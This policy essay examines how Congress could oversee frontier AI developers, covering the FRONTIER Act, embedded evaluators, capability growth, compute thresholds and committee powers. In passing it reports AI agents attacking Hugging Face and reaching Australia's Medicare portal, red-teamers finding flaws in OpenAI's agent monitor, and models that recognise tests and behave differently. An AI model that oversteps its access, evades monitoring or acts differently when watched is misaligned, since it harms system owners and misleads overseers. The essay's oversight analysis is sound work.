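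These powers would suit a review of CAISI, because auditors could compare the center's test reports with the underlying data and tell a committee whether officials had overstated the results. But the audit agency has no general right to a private developer's records. Unless Congress extended that access, the agency could check how the Commerce Department had handled a warning from OpenAI but not whether OpenAI had left something out of it.

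Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is smaller and faster than the American office was. Its advisers interview researchers, officials and companies, then write short briefings for members of both houses. Outside experts review the drafts, and companies cannot veto the text. A committee could learn from such a briefing what an evaluation measures and why it can mislead. But the office cannot demand records, so it would know only what the developer or the government had chosen to share about an unreleased model.

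Without an office of this kind, senators rely on occasional help from outsiders. Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra shared one hour, though Cotra, who had just spent six days on a single incident, could probably have used all of it.

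### Experts inside the companies

The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations would have much better access than any of Congress's own advisers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI-related spending over three years would have to retain one. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the organization could see unredacted records and assessments at any time. It would not have to negotiate over dates and questions as the METR and Redwood researchers did.

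A verifier's findings would not automatically reach a committee, however. The only regular report on verification that Congress would receive under the bill is the audit agency's yearly one, which would cover the verification market and the verifiers' independence. Members could learn from it that verifiers were too close to the companies that hired them, but not what a verifier had concluded about a particular model.

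Members have a strong claim to read a verifier's assessments because the verifier's task is partly political. The verifier would judge whether a developer's controls achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate how likely a safeguard is to fail, but voters might expect elected representatives to judge how much economic benefit would justify a given chance of mass casualties, or at least to see that judgment. Congress could require the verifier to send its full assessment to the two Commerce committees when it sends it to the developer, with protections for trade secrets.

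In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, although no law required it. Anthropic said these embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could watch training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. It chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

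Close access can reveal problems that a document review would miss. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A committee would have little use for the technical details, but it could ask OpenAI whether it had fixed the vulnerabilities.

The companies and evaluators have argued over who controls the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that this did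 not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but would not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies have legitimate secrets to protect. Evaluators who move between rivals could carry valuable ideas between them, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models. But a detail that would help a competitor may also show that a model is dangerous. If the developer alone decides what to remove, a committee can't tell whether it removed a detail to protect a secret or to hide a danger.

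METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was subject to OpenAI's review and approval. METR said it had not changed its conclusions because of that review, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Legislators should heed that warning when a company offers them an outside evaluation in place of its records.

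Neither company's pledge, as reported, includes any commitment to a legislature. A committee could subpoena an evaluator despite a confidentiality agreement, but an evaluator that depends on access developers grant voluntarily has good reason to say as little as possible. Congress could bar enforcement of any contract term that stops an evaluator from giving a named committee its full findings, and could prohibit developers from ending an evaluation in retaliation. Retaliation would be hard to prove, so a fixed term might protect the evaluator better.

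### Nuclear power and medicines

Legislators already oversee nuclear power and medicines, though few of them are engineers or doctors, so it is reasonable to ask why AI should be different. In those fields, members rarely have to judge the technology themselves because an expert regulator does it first. A drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and stations inspectors at every operating plant. A committee mainly has to find out whether the regulator is doing its job, and it can hear from specialists who think it isn't.

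A committee can question an agency well without technical expertise. In November 2004 David Graham, a drug safety official, told the Senate Finance Committee that his agency had mishandled evidence that the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn seven weeks earlier, caused heart attacks. The senators could ask why Graham's superiors had resisted his findings without knowing any pharmacology, but they needed a regulator that had collected the evidence and an official who was willing to testify about it.

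No American agency yet has comparable powers over frontier AI. The objection therefore supports giving an agency compulsory access to developers, with a committee checking the agency's work. It doesn't show that committees could manage with the voluntary arrangements they have now.

People can also use a technology safely without knowing how it works. Doctors could observe the effects of general anesthetics, so they relied on them for more than a century without fully understanding why the drugs put patients to sleep. In principle, a committee could likewise trust good evidence about how a model behaves even if no one can explain how it works internally.

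But such evidence is harder to get for AI. A drug trial can miss rare side effects, as happened with Vioxx, but the drug's chemistry doesn't change because it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and the Apollo study found that such awareness can change a model's behavior. Factory staff may likewise behave better during an inspection, so inspectors arrive unannounced and check records from ordinary days. A committee overseeing AI should similarly ask for evidence from a model's everyday use, and treat a good test score with more caution than a successful drug trial.

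## How fast capability change outruns a mandate

A test result describes a model as it was when tested, and a law's definitions fit the models its drafters knew. Both go out of date faster the more the technology changes between reports.

### Growth between reports

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, its growth over an interval is:

growth = 2^(interval ÷ doubling time)

This formula is usually applied to METR's time horizon at its standard success rate of 50 percent. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it grows 8-fold between yearly reports and 64-fold over a two-year Congress. *METR Time Horizons* cites an earlier METR estimate of seven months, which gives growth of about 3-fold and 11-fold over the same periods.

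The table applies both rates to intervals in the bills and laws.

| Interval | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month: Commerce's limit for less urgent notices under the AI Incident Reporting Act | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months: companies' internal-risk summaries in California | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months: longest gap between verifiers' assessments under the FRONTIER Act | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
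| 1 year: a yearly report | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years: one Congress | 64 times | 11 times |
| 4 years: the European Commission's reports on the whole AI Act | 4,096 times | 116 times |

The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast. Starting from one hour, the faster rate would give 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and nobody has a test that long. METR warned in May 2026 that the tasks it had then could not reliably measure values above 16 hours. Estimates below that limit were also imprecise. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. In January she had guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, her forecasts already seemed "much too conservative" to her.

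The estimate of the doubling time is more robust than the estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied how METR estimates the time people need for each task. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. If the doubling time is four months, a 10 percent margin in either direction puts yearly growth between 6.6-fold and 10-fold. The trend could still be biased if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, and testing for this would require data that METR has not released.

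An 8-fold increase in time horizon also does not mean that a model has become eight times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, largely agrees with the time-horizon measure. The best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with about 8 points a year before April 2024. As a rule of thumb, a gain of five points has gone with one doubling of the time horizon, measured at an 80 percent success rate, so 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or 7-fold growth. For the same models, a committee might therefore conclude that progress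 was steady if it saw only the index, or that it was exploding if it saw only the time horizons.

### Newer readings, and a dispute about them

On 20 November, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

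The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Using internal data from two developers, he calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

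OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still shows rapid change. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. But an agent that fails about half of its three-hour tasks is far less capable than one with a 16-hour time horizon.

Naam's objection is strong if a committee wants to know how soon AI will replace researchers, but weaker for cyberattacks. Benchmarks favor tasks whose success a computer can check, and breaking into a system is usually such a task. The faster rate may therefore be the right one for cyberattacks, which both House bills are meant to cover.

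The fastest estimate comes from METR researchers who worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They found that the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up in Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks. It also reports METR's caution that an index of easily checked tasks may overstate the real improvement. Naam adds that part of the gain was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. If faster progress everywhere halved the doubling time to two months, time horizons would grow 64-fold between yearly reports.

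That estimate depended on models the company had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed. He also notes that the estimate rose from at least 1.5 times to 1.9 times in about six weeks. A yearly report would have included one of those numbers, or perhaps neither if it covered only released models.

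### Six months in Congress

At a four-month doubling, time horizons would have grown almost threefold in the six months after the draft Great American AI Act appeared.

| Date in 2026 | In Congress | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Draft of the Great American AI Act | |
| 18 June | | An OpenAI agent gains access to Australia's Medicare portal |
| July | The House Science Committee approves its bills | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; Anthropic finishes training an unreleased model |
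| 23 July | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | |
| August to October | Obernolte hopes for a hearing in November | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic finishes training two more unreleased models |
| 5 November | | METR publishes its report on Anthropic |
| 19 November | Trahan outlines a revised FRONTIER Act | |
| By 26 November | | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

There is no sign that the November hearing took place. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), a 4 December survey of the AI bills, doesn't mention a hearing and reports no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. In September, Saxena reports, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats had asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Liccardo thought Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting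 for documented harm.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how a bill can be out of date from the start. The FRONTIER Act's printed text is time-stamped the morning of 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, so the drafters could hardly have studied the incident. At the end of November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* noted the arrival of GPT-6.2 Astra. By then, OpenAI had released two further versions of its flagship since the bill's introduction, and no committee appeared to have examined the bill in public.

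Passing the bill would start another series of deadlines. Suppose the president signed a reintroduced version with the same deadlines on 1 July 2027. The Commerce Department would have until 28 December to write the rules for licensing verification organizations. The U.S. House text sets no date for the first license, but if one were issued on 1 April 2028, the largest developers would then have a year to hire a verifier, and the verifier would have up to six months to deliver its first assessment. The assessment could arrive as late as 1 October 2029, 27 months after the signing. Over those 27 months, time horizons would grow about 108-fold at the faster rate and 15-fold at the slower one.

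These are outer limits. The duty to report incidents would start much earlier, because Commerce would have only 180 days to set up a way to receive reports. Congress could also shorten the wait for verification by provisionally licensing evaluators who already work inside the companies.

### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Legislators like this kind of threshold because a developer knows how much computing it has bought, and nobody has to interpret a test. The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Epoch AI estimates that each year a model needs about six times less computing to reach the same capability. The amount needed to match a model that sits exactly on the threshold today is then:

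computing needed = 10²⁶ ÷ 6^(years)

The compute needed to train an equally capable model falls to 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Both figures are well below the bill's threshold, so a developer could train such a model without the law treating it as a frontier model.

Commerce's under secretary could not correct this. The bill lets the official "increase" the threshold by regulation but not lower it, and the review required every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted. Yet the under secretary must choose the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". That instruction conflicts with the ban on lowering the threshold, because better algorithms would usually be a reason to choose a lower number.

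The sponsors may have wanted to protect small companies, since a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would eventually cover many ordinary firms as computing gets cheaper. But the bill already spares small companies its heavier duties through separate tests of revenue and spending. For example, a company has to publish a safety framework only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

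The biggest developers' flagship models will probably stay above the threshold, because these companies also keep increasing their computing. The gap matters more for a lesser-known company that cheaply reproduces last year's capabilities, and for a big developer's smaller models, since the duty to report incidents applies only to frontier models. Having a year to prepare often makes last year's hacking capabilities less dangerous, because companies can fix the flaws a model finds. It reduces the danger much less when a model can help with a biological weapon. Changing "increase" to "increase or decrease" would let officials respond to either case.

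### How the European Union changes its threshold

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also uses training compute to decide which general-purpose models fall under the strictest rules, but its threshold is 10²⁵ operations. If Epoch's estimate holds, in about 15 months that amount will be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, which changes certain details of a law without new legislation. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also apply the strictest rules to a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models already covered. A warning from a panel of independent scientists can prompt that decision.

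After the Commission adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one stops the change. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. That power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it.

Members of Parliament give up the power to rewrite changes they dislike and can only block them. They also can't force the Commission to act, so the procedure protects better against bad changes than against inaction. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is hard to assemble over a technical number.

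Congress could not copy the veto, because *Chadha* bars a single chamber from cancelling an executive decision. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both chambers can overturn a new regulation by an accelerated vote, but the president can veto the result, and presidents rarely want to cancel their own administration's rules. A statute could still require Commerce to send the named committees any proposed change, with the evidence behind it, 90 days before it took effect. This notice would add no delay, because the FRONTIER Act already prevents a new threshold from taking effect until 180 days after publication.

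### Ways to keep a mandate current

Officials can update a threshold, but a committee also needs to hear about changes that no threshold captures. The obvious remedy is to require reports when such changes occur. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have seven days to file a supplemental report if new capabilities meant that a company's safeguards no longer met the standard in its last assessment. The report would go to the Commerce Department and the developer. If the two Commerce committees also received a copy, they would be warned when capabilities changed instead of on a fixed schedule. However, they would be relying on the verifier to decide which changes were important enough to report.

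Congress could reduce that discretion by tying reports to a measurement. A developer might have to report whenever its best model, released or not, gained five points on an agreed index. At the current pace, that would mean a report roughly every four months, and more often if progress sped up. But somebody would have to maintain the index. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model long after release or not at all. Unless Congress funded a public agency to do the measuring, it would be giving a private group influence over when Congress received information.

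Officials can update definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but delegating the definitions to them lets the executive branch decide what the legislature hears about. A Commerce secretary who thought AI rules were a burden could narrow the list of covered models, which would reduce the number of incidents reported to Congress. Requiring notice of each change would expose this but not prevent it. It would be safer to put a minimum list of models and incidents in the statute, let officials add to it freely, and require them to tell the committees why before removing anything.

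A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which forces members to look at the law again. The draft Great American AI Act used one for its most contested provision, which would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. If Congress deadlocked over renewal, the states would regain their powers. But a sunset clause on a committee's right to information would let a deadlock end that right, so developers who disliked it would only have to wait for it to expire.

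A law with an expiry date can lapse before Congress renews it. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025 during a fight over government funding, and Congress did not revive it until November, although few members opposed it. For AI, the duty to report could be permanent and the definitions could be due for review every two years, with the old ones remaining in force until officials or Congress replaced them.

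Continuous access would shorten the delay most. METR left Anthropic on 29 October and published its report a week later, so the findings were about as current as a public document can be. They also changed expert opinion, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration. Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

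The report was up to date, but outsiders could not check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors speed up their own research. A statute could make the evaluators' access permanent and give a committee the unredacted findings. Committee members would still depend on the evaluators to decide what to investigate, and an evaluator who spent a few years inside a company might come to share its assumptions. Rotating the staff would help, but it would leave them with less experience.

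Some campaigners would rather slow the technology than speed up Congress. Phil Aroneanu, who directs Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt frontier development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give legislators time to write a good law. Slower growth would make any reporting interval safer, because capabilities would change less between reports. But a mandatory pause would itself require legislation, and President Trump opposes slowing the industry, so committees still need a mandate that works without one.

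### Questions that change slowly

Much of what a committee needs to know changes more slowly than AI capability. A new model doesn't change whether a verifier depends on fees from the company it inspects, whether a safety agency's head can resist pressure from a minister, or whether officials deliver the reports they owe. The British Cabinet Office weakened the Intelligence and Security Committee over several years by limiting its staff and budget. A yearly report comparing each budget with the last would have been frequent enough to show that.

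Slow institutions have some advantages when AI changes quickly. Companies release models and change their safety policies several times in a single Congress, and long-serving committee staff can remember what a developer promised two versions ago. Stable duties are also easier to enforce. If Congress rewrote its definitions every few months, companies could plausibly claim not to know which ones applied, and the agency would spend much of its time writing guidance.

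A yearly schedule suits the FRONTIER Act's audit of the verification market better than it suits the incident summary, because the audit's findings will usually still be true when the committee reads them.

A committee can check once a year whether an agency received its money, but the amount the agency needs can change within the year, because it depends on how many models the agency must test and how hard they are to test. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. An agency with enough engineers in January could be short of them by autumn. Congress could give the agency a reserve for extra testing when developers release more models than expected, and require it to tell the committee whenever it uses the money.

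## What a committee can do with what it learns

A committee may learn in time that a model is dangerous and still be unable to order anyone to switch it off. Only the developer, a court or an official with the right legal power can do that. The committee has to get one of them to act, and most of its tools work better on agencies than on companies.

### Six levers

| Lever | Does it reach a developer directly? | Does it reach an agency? | Who else has to agree? |
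|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Yes | Yes | Nobody, unless the information is classified |
| Funding | Only if the developer sells to the government | Yes | Both chambers and the president |
| Reauthorization | No | Yes, if its powers or programs expire | Both chambers and the president |
| Confirmation of officials | No | Yes, when a post is vacant | A Senate majority |
| New legislation | Yes | Yes | Both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber |
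| Referral to prosecutors | Yes, if it may have broken the law | Yes, through individual officials | The prosecutor |

Publicity is a committee's fastest option, because the chair can use it alone and on the same day. A developer can lose customers, investors or staff after a disclosure, even if it has broken no law. Classified information takes longer to publish. Under a 1976 resolution, the Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to release a secret, and the president then has five days to object. If he does, the committee can ask the full Senate to decide. The committee has apparently never used this procedure to override a president.

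Congress has complete control over an agency's funding, at least in law. In a 2003 opinion, Justice Reynato Puno of the Philippine Supreme Court cited three American agencies that Congress closed by giving them no money, including the Civilian Conservation Corps. More often, Congress forbids an agency to spend money on a particular activity. But the Appropriations committees write the funding bills, so another committee that learns about an AI incident would first have to persuade their members, who may know nothing about it.

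Reauthorization gives a committee leverage when officials fear that a program's authorization will expire. They often have little reason to, since Congress appropriates hundreds of billions of dollars a year for programs whose authorization has lapsed. CAISI has no founding statute to renew. A developer that disliked a safety agency would also welcome the expiry of the agency's powers.

Only the Senate confirms officials, and the FRONTIER Act would not require confirmation for the official most important to the Act's daily operation. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this under secretary, who would receive incident reports and license verification organizations. The Constitution allows such appointments for lower-ranking officers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, lists the office's many duties, which include charging fees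 to offset its expenses. An official who did not need Senate confirmation and could raise some of the office's money from fees would have less reason to worry about a committee's opinion. Requiring confirmation would give the Senate a say in the appointment, though the post might then stay empty for months while senators argued over a nominee.

New legislation can apply to anyone. The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress cannot pass a law to punish a named company, but it can pass one to protect the government from that company's products. In 2017 it banned federal agencies from using software from the Russian firm Kaspersky, and an appeals court upheld the ban in 2018.

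A referral is a letter that sends evidence to prosecutors, who can ignore it. Committees usually write to the Justice Department, but a state attorney general may be more willing to act against a developer that the president supports. Under the FRONTIER Act, attorneys general who opted in could sue over breaches of the reporting and verification duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A committee that found a missing incident report could therefore send the evidence to California's attorney general if the Justice Department wasn't interested.

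### What the Constitution rules out

None of these powers lets a committee give an order, and Congress cannot create one that does. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration judge had let a student who overstayed his visa remain in the United States, and the House of Representatives had used a power in immigration law to reverse that decision. The Supreme Court ruled that the reversal was unconstitutional because the House had in effect made law without the Senate or the president.

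*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) also barred Congress from controlling the person who carries out the law. A 1985 budget act had let the comptroller general, the head of the Government Accountability Office, decide on spending cuts that the president then had to make. Congress could remove the comptroller general by joint resolution, and the Court held that an official removable in this way could not execute the law.

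Under *Bowsher*, the audit office can report on AI verification organizations, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, but could not license them or suspend a model. Members of Congress could not sit on a board with those powers either. In 1991 the Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports.

Control over funding gives some committees more power than these rulings suggest. In 1984 President Reagan said he would disregard clauses that required NASA to get the Appropriations committees' approval before exceeding certain spending limits. The House committee then proposed to bar NASA from exceeding the limits at all. In response, NASA's administrator, James Beggs, offered to keep seeking the committees' approval informally. No court could enforce such a promise, but an agency that broke it would have to ask the same committees for money the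 next year.

The Commerce Department might make a similar promise about CAISI, such as to consult the committees that fund it before ending a testing agreement. A developer would have no reason to, since it doesn't depend on those committees for its budget.

### Joint oversight committees in the Philippines

The Philippines has tested how far a monitoring committee can go under a constitution with a similar separation of powers. Its Congress often uses a law to create the joint oversight committee that will monitor it. The Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020, for instance, created a committee of 12 that can summon officers, require written reports on how they carried out the act, and report to both chambers every year. At least two members must come from the minority.

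Some earlier laws gave committees more power. A 2003 law on voting from abroad created a joint committee to "monitor and evaluate" how the Commission on Elections carried out the law. The committee could also revise and approve the commission's rules, and no country could have voting by mail without the committee's approval.

Romulo Macalintal, a voter and lawyer, challenged the law. In *Macalintal vs. Commission on Elections*, Justice Austria-Martinez (2003) wrote for the Supreme Court that monitoring was lawful because it could help Congress decide whether to amend the law. The court struck down the approval powers because the constitution makes the election commission independent. That reasoning left open whether a committee could approve the rules of an ordinary government department.

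Puno's separate opinion, which the court adopted on this point, offered a broader scheme. He divided oversight into three kinds:

- Scrutiny uses facts that are readily available. Congress asks for reports, questions officials about their budgets and considers nominees.
- Investigation digs for facts that officials or private people have not offered. It must serve the making of laws, follow published rules and respect witnesses' rights.
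- Supervision means that a committee keeps continuous watch over an agency's work and holds on to part of the power that Congress delegated, usually through a veto.

The court applied this scheme to an ordinary department five years later. A 2005 law rewarded tax and customs officials who beat their revenue targets and allowed the dismissal of those who fell well short. It required a committee of seven senators and seven representatives to approve the implementing rules. In *Abakada Guro Party List vs. Purisima*, the court struck down this approval power, partly on the same grounds as *Chadha*. Justice Corona (2008) wrote that oversight after a law passes must be "limited to scrutiny and investigation". Justice Dante Tinga, concurring, also mentioned the complaint that waiting for a committee's approval delays the law (Lawphil).

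The ruling ended the committee's veto but still allowed it to monitor the officials continuously. The court cited regular reports as an example of lawful monitoring, so a right to be kept informed would survive. The rules at issue also stayed in force, because the officials had published them properly and never needed the committee's approval.

At least one Philippine AI bill, which would require the registration of AI systems, seems to include such a committee, judging by a brief that University of the Philippines researchers submitted to the House in July 2026. UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* says the brief recommended continued monitoring through "the Joint Congressional Oversight Committee". Other proposals were at an early stage. A Senate bill to regulate AI, which Jinggoy Estrada introduced in August 2025, was still in committee when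 Foundation for Media Alternatives' *Regulating Risk* surveyed the field.

If the House bill creates a committee, then under the two rulings it could demand yearly reports from whichever agency kept the register and summon a company's executives to explain an incident, but it could not decide which systems the agency registered.

### What Congress did about Backpage

A committee can publish what it learns from a company's records. A Senate subcommittee published its findings on Backpage on 9 January 2017, and the company closed its adult section in the United States that evening. Many of the advertisements soon reappeared in its dating section.

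Congress then passed an act that made it easier for victims and state prosecutors to pursue websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. President Trump signed it in April 2018, 33 months after the subcommittee's first subpoena. Federal agents had seized Backpage under older laws five days before the signing, and Carl Ferrer pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

The results were mixed. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office found that federal prosecutors had used the act's new criminal offense only once. Much of the market had moved to websites overseas, where American investigators had more trouble getting evidence. Still, the investigation revealed a company's private editing practices, which became grounds for a law, and it had an immediate, though partly cosmetic, effect on the company.

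### The CIA's detention program

Members of Congress learned about the CIA's secret prisons early, but at first this changed nothing. From September 2002 the agency briefed a few congressional leaders on its harsh interrogation methods, which included waterboarding. In February 2003 Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, learned that the CIA planned to destroy a videotape of a prisoner, and she wrote to its general counsel to urge the agency not to. Her letter was classified, so she could not build public support. In November 2005 the agency destroyed 92 tapes.

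Most members of the intelligence committees learned about the CIA's interrogation program in September 2006, the day President Bush made it public. In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, and the Senate committee began to investigate what they had shown. In March 2009 it voted 14 to 1 to study the whole program.

The CIA required the committee's staff to read the documents on computers in a building the agency had leased in Virginia, and contractors checked each document before the staff could see it. The staff eventually received more than six million pages. In 2010 they noticed that about 900 documents or pages they had been able to read were missing. The CIA had removed them, and it apologized after the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, complained to the White House.

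The staff also found an internal CIA review that reached some of the same critical conclusions as their study. The agency believed the staff should never have had it. In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that his staff had searched the committee's part of the computer system. She accused the agency of violating the separation of powers. The CIA's inspector general found that July that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department charged no one, and a CIA review board recommended no discipline.

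The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its report of more than 6,000 pages on the CIA's detention and interrogation program in December 2012, by 9 votes to 6. It published a summary of about 500 pages on 9 December 2014, after months of argument with the CIA over redactions. The full report remains classified. The summary concluded that the interrogation methods had not been an effective way to get intelligence and that the agency had misled Congress and the White House about them. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but disputed the conclusion that the program had produced no unique intelligence. Most of the committee's Republicans also objected that the staff had interviewed none of the people involved, which was partly due to a criminal investigation at the time.

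In November 2015 Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in the Army's published field manual. President Obama had already imposed that limit by executive order in January 2009, so the study didn't stop the program. But the law made the program harder to revive, because a president can cancel an executive order alone but needs Congress to change a law. Within a year, Donald Trump won the presidential election after promising to bring back waterboarding.

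Harman acted earlier than the Senate committee, objecting while the tapes still existed. The committee had records, staff and eventually the freedom to publish, but a law came almost seven years after it began its study. A committee that heard about a dangerous AI model early, but only under Harman's conditions, could expect a result similar to hers.

### A week to stop a model

Suppose an employee shows test results to a Senate committee's staff a week before a model is due for release. The results suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the developer disagrees and intends to go ahead with the release.

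The chair could call the company's chief executive and the Secretary of Commerce that day, and issue a subpoena if the committee's rules allowed it. If the company resisted the subpoena, the committee would get nothing by the release date, and a contempt vote would only punish the company later. Senate rules normally require a week's notice of a hearing, but a committee can shorten this for good reason, so executives could face questions by Thursday. A public hearing might persuade the company to wait, but malicious users might also learn from it what to try if the release went ahead.

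Congress itself can move very quickly when the president wants it to. In 2022 President Biden asked it on 28 November to prevent a national rail strike, and he signed the law on 2 December. President Trump is unlikely to make a similar request about AI. He called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" in September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

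The executive branch can already stop a model indirectly, as it did in June when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. The FRONTIER Act would create a more direct power. If the Secretary of Commerce made a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, he could serve the developer with a provisional order that took effect immediately. He would first have to give the developer a chance to respond or fix the problem, unless the danger left no time for that.

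The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company that ignored an order for a week could owe $70 million for a single continuing violation, and anyone who willfully violated an order could face up to 10 years in prison. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

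A committee that persuaded the Secretary could therefore see the release stopped by the next day. If he refused, the committee could turn to no one else in the federal government. The bill says he "may" issue an order, and courts rarely force officials to use a discretionary power. The under secretary could advise him but not overrule him. The U.S. House text also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

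That clause would usefully stop officials from improvising restrictions, which was the complaint in June. But it might also disable a rival safeguard in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. If Congress passed both bills, the FRONTIER Act could block such an order unless the AI Kill Switch Act expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The sponsors should settle this before either bill advances, because a committee has a better chance of getting action if it can appeal to more than one official.

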